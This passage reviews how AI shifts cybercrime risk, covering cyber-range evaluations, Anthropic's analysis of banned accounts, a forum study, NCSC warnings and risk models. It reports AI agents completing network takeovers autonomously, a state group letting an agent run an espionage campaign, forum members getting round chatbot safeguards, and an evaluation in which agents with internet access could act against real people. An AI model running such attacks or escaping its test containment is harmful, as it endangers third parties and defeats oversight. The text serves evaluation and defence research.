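RAND's exercises took people hours and the agent less than an hour. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built longer tests. Its best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control of it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

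The main measure is the average number of steps an agent completes, usually over ten runs. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Counting steps distinguishes a model that gets halfway from one that fails at the start. AISI also reports how often a model finishes the whole attack.

The number of completed attacks can jump as models improve. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 32 steps in a row in 19% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will do so in 72%. Agents can often retry a failed step, so these percentages are only illustrative. They help explain why a model can do well on separate tasks and still fail to finish an attack, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Google's tests.

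AISI's April evaluation, its May post AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and a July assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), contain these results for The Last Ones:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
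|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese models. GLM-5.2 already had open weights at the time, and Kimi K3's developer planned to release its weights within days.

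The averages don't show how widely a model's results varied between runs. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs in April, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Ten runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the table cannot show whether a model with seven successes is better than one with six. The larger gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models is more convincing, especially since it also appears in the average number of steps completed.

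A step count resembles a script in which the analyst records where each offender gave up. But it gives a step that takes an expert five minutes the same weight as one that takes three hours, and it does not explain why an attempt failed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that such a record cannot show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The step is a technical bottleneck if the model lacked the skill, but a model that lost track of the plan might have stalled just as easily at another step.

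The same evaluation reports costs, which Rodriguez and colleagues wanted evaluators to measure. A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Each figure is the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as GLM-5.2, but a criminal who can afford many attempts might still choose the cheapest model if nobody notices the failures.

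### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models all score too close to full marks for it to distinguish between them. AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, were nearly saturated by May 2026. Six of them would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth when AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to estimate the longest tasks the models can handle.

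Something similar may be happening in human competitions. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams solved every challenge in the company's 2024 business competition, three did in 2025 and 15 did in 2026. The company warns that the number and mix of challenges changed, and the increase does not show how much AI contributed.

The ranges saturated quickly too. No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. In July, The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones on average. AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences could soon no longer be used to tell the most capable models apart.

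Its next ranges were harder. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The Last Ones contains an attack route that its designers put there on purpose, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and no planted route. The agents had to find their own way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the scores:

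| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Several headlines, including Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give a much shorter time, which must come from one of the faster runs. Twelve successes out of twelve make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, but they do not prove that the model always succeeds.

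The stronger defences briefly allowed the test to distinguish between models again. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly mastered The Last Ones but could not solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra now differ only in speed and cost on the test. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

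*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, separate tasks at least once. But it succeeded 59% of the time in scenarios that require a whole attack, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category of a benchmark of real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did better on the benchmark's hard challenges (39%) than on its medium ones (30%), so human labels of difficulty are an unreliable guide to what is difficult for an AI model.

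### When one agent performs every technical step

Bottleneck analysis assumes that an attacker uses AI for some steps and performs the others personally or hires someone, so it matters a great deal whether the AI is better at reconnaissance or at writing malware. But if one agent carries out the entire sequence, a novice gets help with every technical step at once. The cost of a completed attack is then more informative about what the novice can do than which step has the most uplift. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra brought that cost down to $168.

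More realistic ranges may also provide less information about stages. AISI could count steps on The Last Ones because it had planned the route in advance. On a network with no planned route, different runs may take different paths, and the published headline result for Zero Energy is whether an agent reached the goal. Evaluators could still use an agent's logs to sort its actions into stages afterwards, much as criminologists reconstruct a script from case files. Unlike the criminologists, they would also have a record of failed attempts.

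The technical stages still limit weaker agents. Kimi K3 typically stalled about halfway through The Last Ones, so someone relying on it would need to know how to continue from there. Some of the difference between offender types could therefore remain among those who use cheaper, less capable models, even after the best models have removed most of it.

Zero Energy does not show how much the strongest agents would help actual offenders. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and AISI did not test how much they could help a human attacker. The agents began with a connection to the network and had to take control of one part of it. They did not have to choose a victim, deceive an employee or collect a ransom. The range had no real users, so it could not test the deception that business email fraud depends on.

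### Adding defenders

An agent on an undefended range can make mistakes, try every way in and set off alarms without being caught. On a defended network, an attack of many steps gives the defender many chances to notice it. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 3% risk of discovery, defenders would discover the intruder in about 62% of attacks. A test without defenders therefore cannot show whether an agent that completes every step would fail against an alert defender or learn to work more quietly.

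Zero Energy only partly fills this gap. Zorz reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and that no person or AI responded to intrusions. AISI also switched off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, and the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience. That seems sensible, since many organisations have nobody watching for intruders at night or at weekends.

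Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are far more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that beats a tired junior analyst might fail against an experienced team. AI may also strengthen the defence, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a contest that year in which ten student teams and one team run by Anthropic's AI defended networks against live attackers. The AI team used up to 32 agents and finished seventh of the eleven. Its rank is hard to interpret because it faced different attackers from the student teams. Two of the attackers used their own agents, which they controlled closely, against the AI team, while their colleagues attacked the students.

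Automating the defence could make such comparisons fairer, since every attacker would face the same opponent. Prinos and Brush (2026) propose a framework in which AI agents configure a commercial security product and an automated attacker then tests the result. They work for Horizon3.ai, which makes the attacker. Their framework evaluates the defending agents, but researchers could instead keep the defence fixed and compare attackers. Updates change commercial products, so researchers would have to keep using the same version, and the test would gradually become less realistic.

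Realistic tests can also put people outside the test at risk. AISI gave its agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and in July 2026 this meant the agents could act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after this incident. The institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of each run. An agent under those controls has fewer resources than a criminal's agent, so its results may understate what an attacker could do.

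## Records of how attackers use AI

Criminals don't work under such controls, so records of real misuse can cover what a contained test leaves out. AI companies can see what their users ask for, and researchers can read what offenders write to one another on forums. Government agencies also hear from some victims.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others in that period, but the team kept only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They produced a summary of each account's activity, identified the techniques in it and matched them to ATT&CK entries.

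This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Accounts averaged about 17 observations, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so the team probably counted each technique once per account. If so, a technique that a user tried once counts as much as one they used every day for a month.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences (all techniques) | 84.4% |
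| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Impairing a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use AI to prepare an attack and few use it once they are inside a network. Four tactics from the later part of an attack made up only 8.7% of the observations. This fits the Google experts' estimate that building the payload is the most expensive phase. But 80% of the users worked with Claude Code, a programming tool, so the observations may overrepresent the parts of an attack that involve writing programs.

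The codes also don't reliably show when in an attack a user asked for help, because ATT&CK classifies techniques by what they do to the victim. A user who asks for a program to collect files may get the same ATT&CK code as a user who is already collecting them, although the first may never attack anyone.

The shares also depend on how Anthropic selected the accounts. A request for malware is easier to recognise as criminal than a request for a polite email to a treasurer, and heavy users leave more detail than occasional ones. Like Google's 12,000 recorded attempts, the data covers only misuse that one company noticed. Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one attacker, although one person can open several accounts and a gang can share one.

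### What set the highest-risk users apart

Anthropic gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that they would still catch, for example, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. They say the score ranks cases by how concerning they are and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

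The average score was 46.8, but the 54 users who had AI help them move through a network averaged 56.4. No other technique distinguished high-risk users as well. The highest-risk users were also three to five times as likely as the whole group to use AI for certain other tasks inside a network, such as stealing stored passwords. They used AI for preparation about as often as everyone else.

Part of this pattern probably comes from the score itself, which includes harm. Someone already inside a victim's network has usually done more harm than someone still writing code.

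To guard against a similar problem when they examined skill, Guru and colleagues removed the skill component from the score and compared it with what remained. The correlation was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried was an equally poor guide (0.27). According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

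Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That may be right, but there is no comparable figure for unskilled attackers before AI. The way cases were selected could also have narrowed the gap, because an unskilled user who tried only two or three things probably would not have left enough detail to be included.

The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Their behaviour changed much less. The use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, its use for phishing fell by 8.6%, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. A small change in behaviour can push many users over a threshold if most of them were just below it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also write that the number of attackers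 using AI is growing, but a percentage of selected accounts cannot show this.

### An attack that the catalogue could not describe

One attacker scored 100. This group, which was probably working for a state, ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each tried about as many, and several low-risk users tried more. The group was unusual because it had connected Claude Code to ready-made security-testing tools and let it run most of the operation. The AI carried out commands, looked at the results and decided what to do next, and people stepped in at a few key moments.

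ATT&CK has entries for the separate techniques in this attack, but none for an AI system that links them together and directs the attack by itself. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, but that doesn't show it is complete. The team coded the accounts by looking for techniques in the catalogue, so behaviour without an entry could not be recorded. Analysts using any fixed list of stages can likewise find a place for everything they code and still miss the most important change.

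Directing an attack continues from beginning to end, so adding another stage would not solve the problem. Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories that span the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. Evaluators who use a list of stages could note beside each step whether a person or an AI chose it and which of them carried it out. Crime scripts can already record this, because Cornish included the cast in each scene. The record could then distinguish an attack that needed a team for several weeks from one with the same scenes that needed a single person for an afternoon.

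### What offenders tell one another

An AI company sees an attacker's request but often can't see whether the answer helped. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched underground forums for evidence of whether AI was useful to attackers. They considered two possible futures. In the more extreme one, a single person uses AI agents to run a business that used to take a gang. In the milder one, coding assistants let more beginners into cybercrime, but the business stays much the same.

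They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "model". They kept every matching thread that started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. This left 97,895 threads, not all of which are about AI, since "model" can also refer to a phone or a person.

The researchers had too many threads to read closely, so they drew three samples. They picked 300 threads at random across forums and periods, and another 300 across topics that software had identified. They then used a language model running on their own computers to select 2,603 threads about "vibe coding" (writing software by giving an AI instructions in ordinary language) or about hacking with AI in the same way. Two of the researchers analysed all 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

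The language model labelled the remaining 95,292 threads, or 97.3%, as "other". Some of these could still have been about AI and crime, such as a thread about writing romance scam messages with a chatbot, because the model's other labels all concerned vibe coding or hacking. Hughes and colleagues found more varied and more common uses of AI in the two samples that the model had not selected.

About a fifth of the threads that the model selected (2.7% of the total) were irrelevant. That leaves roughly 2,080 threads, or 2.1% of the total, and many of these concerned legal work or hobbies. The model's finer labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong, and the researchers did not use them for any figures. The study therefore has no reliable count of threads about AI used in crime, and its finding that such use was limited is based on what the researchers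 read.

Most of the forum members who found AI useful for coding could already program. They used it to look up error messages and write routine code, though some complained that checking its output used up some of the time it saved. Beginners found it hard to tell when the code was wrong. It was easier for them to use one of the many attack programs on the forums that others had already written and tested.

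Chatbots sold as having no safeguards attracted a lot of excitement, mostly from people asking for free access. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Members also found the safeguards of mainstream models harder to get round over time, and after late 2024 a method usually worked for a week at most. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards slow beginners down even if they do not stop determined offenders.

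AI had made more difference to schemes that already relied on automation and large numbers, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even in these schemes, members described a lot of manual work and falling returns. Some romance scammers thought that potential victims had become more suspicious or had turned to chatbots for company instead. The many small frauds that Talos predicts may face the same difficulty. If AI makes each attempt cheaper for all scammers, victims will receive more attempts and may fall for fewer of them.

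The researchers found almost no discussion of AI agents for cashing out or for running criminal services. They concede that people may keep a good method to themselves, and that little can be learned about closed groups from open forums. But they argue that if AI agents had been working well, somebody would have started selling tools or guides for them. That inference is reasonable given how members of these forums have acted in the past, but it is weaker where good tools are free, because nobody needs to buy them. Forum members did actively trade accounts for the main chatbots, so they evidently wanted access to AI, even if few described what they did with it.

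### The record since December 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, starting roughly where the forum study stops. In most of the hacking cases it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware when they did. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of taking sets of login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

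Anthropic divides the ShinyHunters operation into its own set of stages, which include grading stolen credentials for resale, storing the data and making money from it. These stages are closer to a crime script than to the Cyber Kill Chain. AI also had some part in the selling, as one affiliate was developing an online shop for stolen payment cards while using a victim's AI access.

In its September report, Anthropic says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations and took about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions. Few of the attackers in the other cases sound like novices. They include a state espionage group, experienced data thieves, and a Chinese-speaking team with two computing students, one of whom had been an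 intern at a security company. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they can show that a small operation can do this much harm but not how often one does.

For a month, the activist used only stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid AI service. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner, which is another reason why the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of offenders.

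On 3 November 2026, the chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more vulnerabilities, even though software companies were finding and fixing many more of them. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. This need not conflict with the experts' earlier observation, which concerned newly discovered flaws, because the later report was about attackers using AI agents against weaknesses that defenders have known about for years.

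*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the rise to attackers combining freely available software for automating security tests with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC says this makes attackers faster and more thorough and lets them run many attacks at low cost, but gives them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this is mainly throughput uplift. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale but not to change their goals.

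Martin's article has no figure for the rise. The agency adds that the new tools are noisy and easy to detect, so it will know more about these attacks than about those in which someone quietly used AI to plan or to write code.

### Who gains most

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, expects mid-level attackers to gain the most from AI. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which thinks moderately resourced attackers are "highly likely to benefit the most". According to CSIS, novices often cannot spot mistakes in AI output, while states such as Russia and China are only refining abilities they already had. Groups in between know enough to check the output but used to lack the people to work quickly.

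CrowdStrike's category is about resources, but CSIS interprets it partly as being about skill. The examples are North Korea and Akira, a criminal group that has hit more than 250 organisations. A group with that record may have plenty of skill and lack only staff.

AI may also help experts. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, thinks its use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" makes it more likely that someone will find and exploit vulnerabilities on a large scale, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

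| Source | Period | What it can see | Who seems to gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | Talk on open forums | People who can already program |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts that Anthropic banned and knew well | Users of any skill who apply AI inside a network |
| CSIS, citing CrowdStrike | Mainly 2025 | Security companies' findings | Moderately resourced groups |
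| Anthropic, September report | December 2025 to August 2026 | Notable cases involving Claude | Individuals and small groups |
| NCSC statement | September to November 2026 | Incidents known to the agency | No ranking by skill |

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources discuss different stages of an attack. Whitehouse is describing the search for unknown flaws, where an expert can judge whether a result is real. The attacks in the NCSC's November statement use known weaknesses, which an agent can search for on behalf of someone who knows much less. RAND's trial found signs that novices gained most at the start of an attack.

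The tools also changed over these four years. For much of the period that Hughes and colleagues studied, forum members had only chatbots, while attackers in late 2026 have agents. Both the forum study's findings about 2024 and Anthropic's about 2026 could therefore be right. To check this, someone would have to repeat the forum study with posts from this year.

It also matters whether "gain" means an uplift in capability or in throughput. A gang that goes from ten victims a month to thirty does far more harm than a beginner who breaks into a network for the first time and steals nothing of value, even though the beginner's ability has improved more.

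Commercial interests may bias some of the records. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies benefit when a small experiment looks like a major threat. Anthropic has reasons to publicise its vigilance and the power of its models, but also to avoid suggesting that selling them is dangerous.

### The missing comparison

None of these sources shows what the same offenders would have done without AI. If a gang's victims rise from ten a month to thirty after it adopts an agent, some of the increase may come from new members or from a flaw that became public in the same month. As with the teams in the Hack The Box competition, gangs that haven't adopted AI are a poor comparison, because more ambitious gangs probably adopt it first. Anthropic's statement that campaigns like the activist's would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is its investigators' judgement.

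Unlike police files, a provider's logs include people who never reached a victim. Researchers could look at where these users stop, which might reveal bottlenecks that don't appear in case files. They would still have to work out why a user stopped, since the person may have given up, succeeded, lost the account or moved to another model.

Attackers who switch to open models can drop out of the provider's logs, and the NCSC names cheap open models as one cause of the rise it saw. If the most determined offenders leave first, misuse could appear to become less serious in Anthropic's records while it is getting worse.

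## Risk models that combine the stages

Records of misuse show what attackers do with AI, but not how much extra harm it causes. Trials can measure the difference AI makes in a few exercises, but nobody can run a trial in which a state agency spies on a foreign government. Some researchers instead build risk models, which estimate each part of an attack with and without AI and then calculate how the changes affect the whole attack. The parts have to be combined because a high score at one stage is weak evidence of harm, since the attacker may still fail at the next stage, lose interest or find nothing worth stealing.

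### Multiplying the steps

If an attack works only when every step succeeds, its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. Here is an invented extortion attempt with four steps:

| Step | Without AI | AI perfects the search for victims | AI doubles the chance of breaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a suitable victim | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Break into the network | 20% | 20% | 40% |
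| Encrypt the files | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Collect the ransom | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 7.6% | 8.0% | 15.2% |

Perfecting the search for victims barely raises the overall chance of success, because the attacker already nearly always succeeded at that step. Perfecting a step that succeeds with probability *p* can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*, which is about 1.05 for finding a victim and 5 for breaking in. This rule identifies steps that stop many attempts, whereas Google's cost survey was designed to identify expensive steps.

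Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the exact chance of completing them all if each rate is measured among attackers who have completed all the earlier steps. Evaluators usually test skills separately, and multiplying those results assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose half of all attackers can do step one and half can do step two. A quarter can do both if the skills are unrelated, but half can if the same people have both skills.

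The calculation also assumes one try per step. If an intruder has a 20% chance of breaking in on each attempt and can make ten independent attempts without alerting the victim, the chance of at least one success is 89%. Collecting the ransom then becomes the step most likely to fail.

Finally, the attacker in the table has to carry out every step personally. An attacker who can buy access to the network from another criminal skips the 20% step. AI might save that attacker the purchase price, but it would barely change the chance of success.

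### Nine scenarios

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI estimated the yearly economic damage from nine types of attack. They multiplied four factors:

expected annual harm = number of offenders × attempts per offender per year × chance of success × damage per success

Each scenario pairs an attack with an offender type from a five-level scale developed at RAND. At level 1, one person with limited expertise spends a few days and up to $1,000 on an operation. At level 5, about 1,000 experts spend years and up to $1 billion. The last two columns show the estimated effect of the best AI available in 2025:

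| Offender level | Attack | Expected annual harm | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and business email compromise | Rises most | Rises |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion with bought login details | Rises | Does not rise |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell | Rises | Rises |
| 3 | Denial of service | Rises | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rises | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Falls | Rises |
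| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Rises | Rises |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Rises | Rises |
| 5 | Espionage | Falls | Does not rise |

The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the rises in seven of the nine scenarios do not show that AI increases the harm from most cyberattacks.

They calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of only those ATT&CK tactics whose failure would stop it. They asked for the chance of each tactic given that the previous one had succeeded, so the calculation doesn't assume that the tactics are independent. Where an attacker can use either of two independent techniques, with chances of success A and B, they used A + B − AB. Techniques that work 30% and 40% of the time would together give a 58% chance.

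The models also assume that a tactic either succeeds or fails, although a real intruder may steal half the data. An attacker may use one tactic several times, but the estimator has to give one figure for all those uses. Bought services were especially hard to model. In the scenario about selling login details, most of the harm occurs after the sale, when somebody else uses the details. The researchers had to estimate that part roughly, and they suggest linking several risk models in future.

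### From test scores to harm

The risk model has three AI conditions. In the baseline, offenders have no AI, or AI that cannot solve the model's easiest benchmark task. In the "state of the art" condition, they have AI that solves 55% of the capture-the-flag benchmark and 12.5% of the benchmark of real software flaws. In the "saturated" condition, the AI reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. Given how quickly AI models have improved since 2025, the saturated condition probably now describes the strongest ones better than the "state of the art" condition does.

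Somebody then has to judge what a test score means for crime. The researchers described the hardest task that an imagined AI could solve and asked estimators questions such as how many offenders would attempt this type of attack if they had it. The estimators gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A computer program repeatedly drew a value for each factor from these ranges and multiplied the values together. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

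The answers assume that all the offenders in a scenario use AI fully and that no safeguard stops them. They also leave out any response by defenders.

### More attacks, or better ones

The researchers define "volume uplift" as the change in the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (offenders with AI × attempts per offender with AI) ÷ (offenders without AI × attempts per offender without AI)

If 1,000 offenders each make ten attempts a year, they make 10,000 in total. If AI attracts another 500 offenders and doubles everyone's rate, the total rises to 30,000, a volume uplift of 3. Volume uplift doesn't measure how many attempts succeed or how much damage they do. If these offenders moved to smaller victims, as Talos predicts, and the average loss per attempt fell by two thirds, total harm would stay the same but more people would suffer it.

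Volume rose most for level 1 phishing and the level 2 data breach, with both the state-of-the-art and the saturated AI. It fell for espionage with the state-of-the-art AI. Volume helps explain why expected harm rises in the data breach scenario even though the chance of success does not.

The researchers found no consistent link between an offender's capability level and the increase in total harm, so the results don't show that AI mainly helps the least capable offenders. The large rise for phishing has the weakest support from testing because neither benchmark involves deceiving anyone.

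"Target uplift" is a separate measure of whether AI lets offenders attack larger victims. The researchers found no clear sign of this for ransomware. More offenders attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones barely changed. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew more slowly.

AI raised the chance of success most for three ATT&CK tactics: getting into the network, running malicious code, and causing the final damage. This ranking cannot show how useful AI is for preparation, because the researchers often set the success rate of preparation at 100%, on the grounds that an attack without it would never start. They counted better preparation as a higher chance of success at later steps. The ranking therefore need not conflict with Anthropic's records, in which most attackers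 used AI for preparation.

### When an AI model supplies the estimates

Human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The nine gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Each person had to make up to 50 estimates, and the process took weeks or months.

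For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. Most of the findings about how much AI helps criminals are therefore based on an AI model's estimates.

Both humans and Claude estimated the small-company scenario, so their answers can be compared. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of offenders were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. If Claude's estimates were equally conservative elsewhere, the other eight results are too low.

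The fall in espionage may be partly an artefact. Claude's reasoning was that the AI of the time could mislead skilled spies and slow them down, which is plausible. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, and this can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. For quantities, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a distribution whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the limits and *m* is the most likely value. Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 2 to 198 and is most likely 10, so its mean is 40. If the estimate with AI runs from 8 to 16 and is most likely 12, its mean is 12, which is 70% lower than the baseline's even though the most likely value is a fifth higher.

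The researchers note this problem and warn against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks, but a fall caused by the width of a range also makes comparisons misleading.

### A simpler model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), take nearly the opposite approach in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They study a single danger, worms that destroy or encrypt data on large numbers of computers. They estimate that two such worms in 2017 caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage.

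Their risk model has only one technical bottleneck, developing an "elite exploit". This is an attack on very widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control without the victim having to click on anything. The events of 2017 support this choice. Both worms used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency within two months of the exploits being leaked, so the remaining work evidently did not take long. The risk model can also leave out the recruitment of money mules, which matters a great deal in fraud, because a worm meant only to destroy data doesn't need them.

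Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, based on the same RAND scale. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. They then combine the classes:

expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the first class attacks within a year, and so on. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The formula covers only the year's first major worm, since that worm might prompt imitators or better defences.

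In a hypothetical example with two classes of attacker, lone professionals have a 2% chance of being able to build a worm and a 90% chance of wanting to release one, while states have a 90% chance of being able to and a 10% chance of wanting to. The yearly chance of an attack is about 11%. If AI makes states certain to be able to build a worm, that chance rises to about 12%. If AI instead raises the professionals' chance of being able to build one to 25%, the chance of an attack rises to about 30%. Extra ability adds the most risk when it goes to people who want to cause harm but can't. Halstead and Righetti expect that many people would be willing to release a worm, because individual hackers regularly released damaging ones between 1998 and 2005, before better security made this much harder.

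In a 2025 survey, a small group of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, were asked how the risk would change if a study found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. Asking about an uplift study avoided the need to guess what a capture-the-flag score means for a human attacker, but nobody has run such a study.

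The median expert thought this ability would raise the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 by a factor of 3.5, to 41%. The median superforecaster expected the chance to triple, to 15%. Halstead and Righetti conclude from the risk model that the ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage.

The groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about which attackers it would come from. Similar totals can hide such differences. For example, one person might put the chance that an attacker is capable at 50% and the chance that they are willing at 10%, while another puts these at 5% and 100%. Multiplying gives 5% in both cases, but the first person should worry about more people wanting to attack, and the second about more people becoming able to attack.

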